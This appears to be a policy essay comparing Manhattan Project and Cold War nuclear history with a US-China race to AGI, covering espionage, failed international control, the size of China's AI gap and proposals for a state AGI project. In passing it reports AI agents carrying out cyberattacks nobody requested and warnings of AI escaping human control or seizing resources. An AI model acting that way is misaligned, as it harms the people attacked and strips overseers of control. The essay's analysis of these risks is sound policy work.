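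The race against Germany thus helped the Soviet Union, which was not then the feared rival, to build a bomb. British and American secrecy seems to have held against Germany, which was not trying to build one, but it failed to stop spies working for the Soviet Union, an ally that soon was. The Soviet Union had its own physicists and would have built a bomb eventually, but the spies are usually estimated to have sped up the work by one or two years. That estimate leaves out the proof at Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Soviets also owed to the Manhattan Project.

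Ord concludes that even a project with the security of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to reach rivals within two months to two years. The plutonium idea took longer than that. Ord acknowledges that few countries have had as many willing helpers abroad as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, but still expects spying to work well. Ord therefore argues that AI developers cannot count on a lead that would let them leave safety research until the end.

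### What four years of monopoly were worth

A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for a country to impose its will on rivals. For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to do that. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at about 7 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. At its late-1945 rate, Hanford alone could have supplied plutonium for more than 30 bombs a year, so the country had not kept up its wartime pace.

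Seven bombs as deadly as the one at Hiroshima, which killed 140,000 people within five months, would have killed about a million. But by Ord's figures, the Soviet Union had lost about 500,000 civilians to conventional bombing during the war and had kept fighting. It is also unlikely that all seven would have reached their targets. None of the bases in the war plans had the pits needed to load atomic bombs into aircraft, and American planners had little idea where the important Soviet sites were.

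The Soviet Union could also have struck back without atomic weapons. It kept 175 army divisions after demobilising, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers in continental Europe. American planners expected that in a war the Soviet army would overrun Europe and hold it for at least a year.

As a result, threats had little effect. James Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Russians more manageable, but he found that it did not help him in negotiations, and by the end of 1945 he had turned to cooperation. Stalin does not seem to have been very frightened of the bomb, though he did take it as a threat. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin and his colleagues saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union.

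While the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, several of its generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the government did not use force because the public was tired of war, the armed forces had shrunk, and a strike on Soviet plants would probably have led to a general war. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since officials who expected the monopoly to last for many years saw no urgent reason to exploit it. Many opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

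The monopoly may still have had some defensive value. American officials thought the bomb discouraged a Soviet invasion of western Europe, and nobody can show that they were wrong. But many in the American military believed the Soviet Union wanted to avoid war anyway.

The American stockpile passed 100 bombs in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. One or two more years of monopoly would therefore have been worth more to the United States than the first four, so the espionage mattered more than the time it saved the Soviets would suggest. Even 100 bombs, however, might not have been enough to coerce Stalin.

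### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr had tried to prevent a race with the Soviet Union before the bomb existed. In 1944 he proposed that the Americans and British tell Stalin about the project and open talks on international control, meaning joint supervision of atomic energy by all the powers. His memorandum for Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing weapons.

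Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, and that Churchill blocked Bohr's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr met Churchill first, in May, and Roosevelt in August. In their account, Bohr wrongly believed he had won Roosevelt over, but had mainly made himself look like a security risk. The September 1944 agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposals, supports their account.

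Ord thinks that, in hindsight, there was little to lose by telling Stalin, who already had the secrets. The main news for him would have been that his allies were willing to share them. It is much harder to say whether that would have changed his behaviour, and Ord does not claim it would have prevented the Cold War.

### The plans of 1946

After Hiroshima, international control became official American policy. Consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer drafted a detailed plan in March 1946 for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The consultants thought that if countries kept their own dangerous plants, inspectors could not stop them from cheating. So they proposed that a new United Nations authority own all the uranium and run all the dangerous plants. The authority would spread its plants among several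 countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and he made several changes to it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
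|---|---|---|---|
| Control of uranium | UN authority owns and mines it | Private firms keep mining and refining | No international ownership |
| First step | Countries share information in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end, with no date for stopping production | Reduced in stages as controls take effect | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
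| Violations | Spread of plants limits the gain from cheating | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country's own laws; the veto remains |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Americans would not disarm before controls were in place. According to Gosling, the Soviets held that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, describes American officials disagreeing about the veto but never considering concessions on the staged plan as a whole. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the matter.

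### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the negotiations overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking alone could have prevented it.

The hardest problem was inspection. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet programme would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, giving the United States targets for its bombers. The order of the plan's stages made this worse. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before the United States committed itself to anything.

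American support for international control was also weak. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the Soviet army, and most expected the United States to stay ahead in any arms race. In a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. International control lost much of its remaining support when news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. Espionage had shortened the American lead, and it also damaged the main attempt to prevent the next race.

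Zaidi and Dafoe give less weight to mistakes, though they found many. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and made the veto his central issue. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it with or without the Security Council's permission.

Many historians go further and believe that Stalin would have refused any terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that he would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty or might lock in the American monopoly, even briefly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

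Gromyko's recollection came long after the events, but the timing supports it. Stalin ordered the crash programme in August 1945, before anyone had offered him a plan for international control. He also firmly opposed foreign inspectors, and no such plan could have worked without them.

It is safer to say that Stalin would have refused any terms the United States was likely to offer than that he would have refused any terms at all. Gromyko said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The Americans never offered to disarm early, so nobody learned how Stalin would have answered. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. They think the outcome would have changed only under very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries of equal strength.

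The Soviet test that ended the American monopoly almost immediately started a new race by spurring the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew some of its energy from fusion, and in 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb, so this time the American lead lasted three years at most.

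## Whether AGI development is a race in the wartime sense

In 1942 the United States was racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not building one. When the United States later raced to build a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was racing too. AGI development could resemble either case. History can suggest what to look for, but which case it resembles depends on what companies and governments are doing in 2026.

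### What a single precedent can show

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics usually object that the technologies differ too much. An atomic bomb is one kind of weapon, which governments built from scarce materials, while AI is software with uses across the economy, and private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but finds the comparison useful in three ways that do not require close similarity. First, nuclear strategy provides concepts such as mutual assured destruction, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", where each power holds back from seeking dominance because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. Second, failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. Third, because governments once seriously discussed giving up national control of uranium, people can propose equally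 ambitious plans for AI without sounding absurd.

Despite these uses, the wartime case cannot support predictions. It shows that a government can race when no rival is racing against it, but one case cannot show how often that happens. Hindsight also makes the mistake look more obvious than it was, because readers now know how the German project ended.

The choice of precedent also affects which questions writers ask. They often choose nuclear weapons because these, like advanced AI, could do harm on a global scale. That is a good reason to study them, but it has no bearing on whether a particular rival is racing. Some of the works Hatz reviewed compare AI with the space race, in which prestige was a major motive, or with races for patents. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so people who think the comparison useless are largely missing from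 the review. Even so, the reviewed scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon.

### The argument from mistaken races

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) uses the wartime case as a warning. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The Allies hurried to build an atomic bomb before a rival that had decided not to build one.
2. In the late 1950s the United States made the same mistake about Soviet long-range missiles, in the episode known as the "missile gap".
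3. Both efforts brought forward dangerous weapons.
4. People who worry about AI could make this mistake again, most likely over China.

Belfield concludes that nobody should support a "sprint" to AGI without being highly confident that a rival is sprinting. He uses "sprint" to mean an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project in its peak year, which would cost the United States about $84 billion a year.

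Fears of a missile gap began with real Soviet successes. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In November an official study, the Gaither Report, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, did not join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

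When a new intelligence estimate in June 1961 found only four Soviet missiles, Ellsberg concluded that he had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as numbers. For a few years the Soviet Union could have tried to build a force able to disarm the United States, but it had chosen not to. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The US government then classified the new estimate above top secret, so the mistake persisted.

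This case does not match the German one as closely as Belfield suggests. Germany never began to build a bomb, whereas the Soviet Union successfully tested a long-range missile more than a year before the United States did. The Americans correctly believed that their rival had the technology but misjudged how many missiles it was building.

Support for the third premise is also uneven. Belfield estimates the missile programme brought the build-up forward by about five years, which is how long the Soviet Union waited before starting its own. He also suggests the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, but that figure is a guess. The MAUD Committee had thought the bomb worth having even if the war ended first, so Britain or the United States might well have built one soon after the war.

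### Two objections to Belfield

Readers of the essay raised two strong objections in the comments. A reader called Christian argued that Belfield was relying on hindsight. He said that nobody in 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and that it would have been so terrible for Hitler to have the only atomic weapons that it was right to build a bomb as insurance. Belfield largely agrees about the early years, but replies that accurate information would still have been valuable in 1942, and that in both cases the build-up continued after the truth came out.

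The argument for racing as insurance against a rival is weaker for AGI than it was for the bomb. In 1942 the insurance cost mainly money, and the physicists soon satisfied themselves that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. For anyone who thinks a hurried AGI could escape human control, racing makes one disaster more likely in order to prevent another. Such a person needs a much higher probability that the rival is racing to justify doing the same.

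Another reader, Stefan, objected that two chosen cases do not make a pattern, and that Belfield mentions cases of the opposite error but draws no lesson from them. Setting the essay's examples beside the Japanese navy's wartime judgement gives a mixed record:

| Case | What a government believed | What its rival was doing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942 | It might be ahead in building a bomb | Small-scale research | Overestimate |
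| United States, as seen by Japan in 1943 | It could not finish a bomb during the war | It finished one in 1945 | Underestimate |
| Soviet bomb, 1940s | It was about a decade away | It tested one in 1949 | Underestimate |
| Soviet bombers, 1954 to 1957 | It had hundreds with long range | It had 30 of the M-4 type in 1956 | Overestimate |
| Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961 | It would soon have hundreds | It had four | Overestimate |
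| American biological weapons, 1970s | It would cheat on the treaty banning them | It had ended its programme | Overestimate |

Belfield collected most of these cases to illustrate overestimates, so the count of four overestimates and two underestimates is weak evidence about which error is more common. He accepts Stefan's point, and says he wanted to give readers a cautionary tale to remember before they back a sprint, not to claim that most sprints are mistaken. Read that way, the essay gives a reason to check on a rival but no evidence about what one would find.

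The biological weapons case shows how hard it can be to check a rival's intentions, even when the rival states them truthfully. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was giving up these weapons, and it did. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and, partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Companies and countries

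The clearest race in AI is between American companies, which chase the same prize and react to one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes them as racing for market share and investors' money, and judged in September that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was winning. The companies sell similar products and can see each other's releases.

The contest among American AI companies would continue even if China had no AI industry, so their speed is poor evidence that the United States and China are racing. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that China is too far behind for an American slowdown to endanger the West's lead.

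Both governments nevertheless talk as if their countries are racing. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports. That month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

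But winning could mean different things. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A slightly higher test score may bring little advantage if the rival releases a better model a month later. The prize was easier to define in 1942, since a country either had a bomb or did not.

There is evidence that China wants its AI models to be widely used at least as much as it wants to have the best one. Its leading companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes open weights as a means to China's goal of AI supremacy by 2030. It cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early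 2025 to 63% in July 2026.

Those figures exaggerate China's position because they omit companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Even on OpenRouter, providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies may be winning the contest for cheap, widespread use while American companies win more of the paying customers.

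### How large the gap is

Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, outsiders often use the gap between open and closed models to measure the American lead:

| Source | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best public closed models on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, by the length of task they can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
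| Epoch AI, a research group cited in the same article | Open and closed models | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, in a discussion below the article | DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model of April 2026, and earlier closed models | 5 to 9 months |

Raschka counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it, so the measured lag depends on the choice of test. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranks an earlier Moonshot model second on an index by the testing company Vals AI, while @IT reports that the same model came tenth on version 2 of the index. All four estimates still put the gap at less than a year, whereas the American lead in atomic weapons lasted more than four years.

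Mozilla's figures also suggest that the gap is closing. By its estimate, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models were 4.4 months ahead, or 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

This forecast is weak. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. A follower can also improve quickly by copying the leader, yet be unable to overtake it that way. American companies accuse Chinese ones of unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If distillation explains much of the Chinese progress, that progress should slow as the Chinese models approach the ones they are copying.

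Comparing public models also leaves out part of the contest. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses an OpenAI graph of how well its models predict text, which shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the next internal model. The American lead may be longer than the public comparison suggests. But @IT reports that developers are generally taking longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, so open-weight models may also understate what Chinese companies have.

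The lead could grow if China remains short of advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats computing power as one of the few scarce inputs that export controls can restrict, since China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people. The House Select Committee on China blames inferior chipmaking equipment for China's weaker chips, its reliance on computing rented abroad, and its lagging models.

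These sources favour export controls, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker competitors. But Interconnects also confirms the shortage, while praising Moonshot for matching American companies with far fewer resources. Its account shows that the shortage has not prevented a Chinese company from staying close to its American rivals.

In 1942 the Americans could only guess at German progress, but in 2026 anyone with enough computers can download one of China's best models and test it. Belfield's warning about a rival that is not racing therefore does not apply to the contest over current models, because China is clearly competing in it.

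### What China is trying to build

It is less clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. In an article in Mint, some engineers at leading Chinese companies said that an existential threat from AI seemed distant, and researchers there said they were months or more behind the Americans. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that people in American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced.

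Chinese officials know the argument that humans could lose control of AI. In 2025 China's internet regulator wrote that AI might undergo sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources by itself and compete with humanity for control. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. He then criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI, apparently referring to the American chip controls.

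In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a government so willing to suppress potential harms is not slowing AI research. Chinese leaders may not expect superintelligence soon, in which case they are probably not racing to build it. Or they may expect it and want to have it first. Their public warnings are consistent with both explanations.

The best evidence for a race to superintelligence comes from the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Tang Jie, a co-founder, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years working on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for what he called "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI systems make decisions. Tang's statement is much stronger evidence of intent than the Allies had about Germany, but it does not show that the Chinese government shares his goal or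 would pay for it.

State spending gives little sign of a sprint. @IT mentions a state fund of about $8 billion among the ways China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Even if China spent the whole fund in one year, that would be less than a tenth of Belfield's $84 billion. But companies also spend their own money, and a government can support them in ways other than a fund.

China does adjust its efforts to what American companies do. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai said it had done so. Reports of German atomic research had prompted British and American efforts in much the same way.

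### Amodei's essay and the China condition

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on common limits among democratic countries, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

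Under the proposal, as Bauschard summarises it, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei argues that if those projects got ahead, they would take risks that American companies avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore also wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

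The condition leaves very little time. Amodei writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Raschka's 93 days are only a quarter of a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, which no American lead could provide. The available time may be somewhat longer than the public gap suggests, because American companies have unreleased models. It would also be longer if Chinese companies depend on distillation, since they would have less to copy when American companies slowed down.

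Chinese state media treated the essay as a move in the race. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Standard, and a foreign ministry spokesman used similar language. (Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi, which overstates its weight.) China Daily suggested that the American companies wanted to hold back China, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also said that treating AI as a contest with one winner would make cooperation on its risks harder.

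American critics disagree. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to look for other evidence, although a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Anthropic had argued for chip controls at least nine months earlier, in Chhabra's testimony.

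Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei says a Chinese lead would be dangerous without explaining how a better model would lead to military domination, which would also require factories, energy, minerals and trained soldiers. He adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes when discussing China that AI will remain under government control. Bauschard's most serious warning is that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or American interests before the American advantage became permanent.

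In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By his own account, a leading company helps create the competition that it gives as a reason for not stopping.

### What evidence would settle it

There is evidence both that the race is real and that American companies and officials partly create it. Chinese companies are close behind, at least one of them says it is pursuing self-improving AI, and leaders in both countries speak of winning. But American announcements and chip controls also give China reasons to hurry. The two conclusions are compatible, and the Mythos episode fits both, because each side in a race reacts to the other. They lead to different predictions about what China would do if the Americans slowed down.

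Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Nobody has tried such a pause, but it would provide better evidence of China's intentions than any statement. If Chinese companies kept pushing towards superintelligence, that would show they were pursuing it independently of the Americans, whereas if they slowed down too, or turned to selling what they had, it would show that the race had depended largely on the United States.

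The test is risky because a three-month lead leaves little time to interpret the result. China's hostile reaction to Amodei's essay is no substitute for the test. Amodei had combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls, so the reaction is not evidence of how China would answer an offer of a slowdown without those controls, just as Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan was not evidence of how he would have answered early American disarmament. The two governments have at least begun to talk, and Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

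Less dramatic evidence would help in the meantime. Belfield suggests tracking the location and use of a rival's computing power, its government's spending, and whether leading researchers stop publishing. The use of computing power is probably the most informative of these. A country preparing for superintelligence would devote a growing share of its chips to training larger models and automating AI research, while a country seeking wide adoption would use more of them to serve customers. However, it is harder for outsiders to see how chips are used than to count large data centres.

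If Chinese companies stopped releasing their models' weights, their intentions would be harder to judge. Some Americans would suspect a secret sprint, but RedMonk finds that commercial reasons increasingly explain such delays. Someone has to be responsible for telling these explanations apart. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that any government-run AGI project include a body to track rivals' progress. The Manhattan Project had no such body until the autumn of 1943.

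If American companies are hurrying mainly because they fear China, we would expect them to become more cautious whenever their lead grows. If chip controls widen that lead to a year and the companies use none of that time for safety, fear of China is probably not their main reason for hurrying.

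## The argument for a Manhattan Project for AGI, premise by premise

If the United States is racing China to AGI, its government could take over the work, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1942. A few Americans have proposed or predicted this since 2024, and many more have used the name "Manhattan Project" for something smaller.

### Proposals, slogans and actual programmes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI its best-known form in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mostly as a forecast. He expected that between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed. His reasons were military. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, quotes him as saying that countries with superintelligence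 would have "complete dominance" over those without it.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI and acquire it (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission wanted multi-year government contracts for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. It did not ask for a new Los Alamos, so its plan resembles Groves's contracts and priority ratings more than his secret laboratory.

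Other uses of the name were slogans. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge. His department has also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data so that scientists can use AI in research. The historian Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, says that the White House linked the mission to the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is not to build AGI.

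The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is much less like Aschenbrenner's forecast than its name suggests. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a team of four officials, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that will coordinate the government's work on AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the team has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. We can infer little from the name, because five days earlier Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.

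| Date | Proposal or programme | Would the government build AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* | Yes, as a forecast |
| November 2024 | US-China commission's recommendation | It would pay companies to |
| February 2025 | Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" | No, a slogan |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | No, it applies AI to science |
| June 2026 | Order asking companies to submit powerful models for review before release | No, the government reviews them |
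| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | No, it coordinates policy |

None of these has yet produced a government project to build AGI. The Force's report, due around the start of February 2027, could recommend one.

The full argument for such a project needs four premises:

1. A concentrated state effort would bring AGI much sooner than private companies will.
2. The state could keep the result from its rivals.
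3. Being first would give a decisive advantage.
4. The winner would control what it had built.

If the four premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

### Whether a state effort would be faster

Money can speed up a project only if people know what to spend it on. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes this in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how far researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. The paper argues that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have listed the parts of the problem. By 1942 physicists could list them, and the project had reached what the paper calls a "runway", a stage when a huge injection of money can shorten a decade or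 more of work to a few years.

In 2020, Levin and Maas saw three possibilities for AGI. They thought it most likely that the field still needed basic discoveries before it reached the runway, the stage at which more money could speed up progress. The field might already be there if enlarging existing models was enough. Or there might never be a runway, because AGI would come suddenly from one cheap idea that funding could not speed up. Governments can also misjudge which case they are in. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on what Levin and Maas regard as a premature attempt at AGI.

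Martin and Halina made a similar objection in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in about 2019. They argued that the hard science of the bomb was finished before the project began, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. They exaggerate how settled the physics was, since plutonium-240 and xenon-135 both nearly wrecked the project after 1942. Their objection has also weakened since they made it, because companies have made AI far more capable largely by training bigger models on more data, without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

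Another of their points has held up better. After the test in New Mexico, everyone on the project knew it had succeeded, but researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. Groves's managers could compare three very different factories by the kilograms each delivered, but the head of an AGI project would have test scores, which are a less reliable guide to how much work remains.

Levin and Maas suggested watching investors for a sign that the runway had arrived. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and they reasoned that technology companies would be spending far more if anyone could show them that AGI was close. Those companies now are spending far more. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, and Meta, which owns Facebook, about $72 billion. American GDP that year was roughly $31 trillion, so the two companies'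 share was

(91 + 72) ÷ 31,000 ≈ 0.53%

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP in 1944, its most expensive year. Alphabet and Meta together matched that share if at least three-quarters of their spending was for AI, though they also run search engines and social networks and build outside the United States. Amazon and Microsoft each spent more than Meta. Levin and Maas had thought that private funders effectively could not pay for an effort on this scale.

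Heavy spending on AI shows that investors expect large profits, though not necessarily AGI. It also undermines the idea that a government could transform the field by spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did in 1944. That share would now be about $124 billion a year, less than Alphabet and Meta spent combined. Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-style effort as 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects. Ten times Alphabet's spending would be over $900 billion a year, or about 3% of GDP.

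A government could gain more by pooling what companies already have. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) counts about five leading American companies. If they were equal in size, a merged project would have five times the resources of any one of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in training AI has doubled every year for nearly a decade. A fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings, so the merger would bring a one-time gain equal to a little over two years of ordinary growth. It would also end a contest in which several companies try different methods. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods at once to protect itself against choosing the wrong one.

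Setting up a state project takes time too. Suppose the reorganisation halts progress for a year and then doubles its speed. If AGI were ten years away without the project, it would arrive in 1 + 10/2 = 6 years with it, a saving of four. If AGI were two years away, it would arrive in 1 + 2/2 = 2 years, and the project would save nothing. People are most likely to call for a crash programme when they think AGI is near, which is when the programme can save the least time.

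The wartime government also had no bomb industry to take over. AI, as Tooze points out, grew out of search engines and advertising, and technology companies paid for it from their own cash before turning to Wall Street. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, the former deputy energy secretary Poneman (2024) concludes that it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology, because private companies have most of the people, money and intellectual property. The government could still help those companies build power stations and data centres faster, which would plausibly bring AGI forward somewhat without a Manhattan Project.

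### Whether the state could keep the result

Soviet spies could send home descriptions of the atomic bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build their own reactors and plants like those at Hanford.

A thief who stole an AI model would get much more than a description. The model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it would take

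8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. The thief would still need advanced chips to run the model, so Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Controls on chips would limit how widely a rival could use a stolen model without denying it the model altogether.

Ordinary business also spreads AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that companies make models widely available because that is how they earn money. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, calls the spread of the technology since 2017 irreversible and says an attempt to contain it would probably fail. That is right about the basic methods,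 which researchers published, but a government might still be able to protect a new method or unreleased weights.

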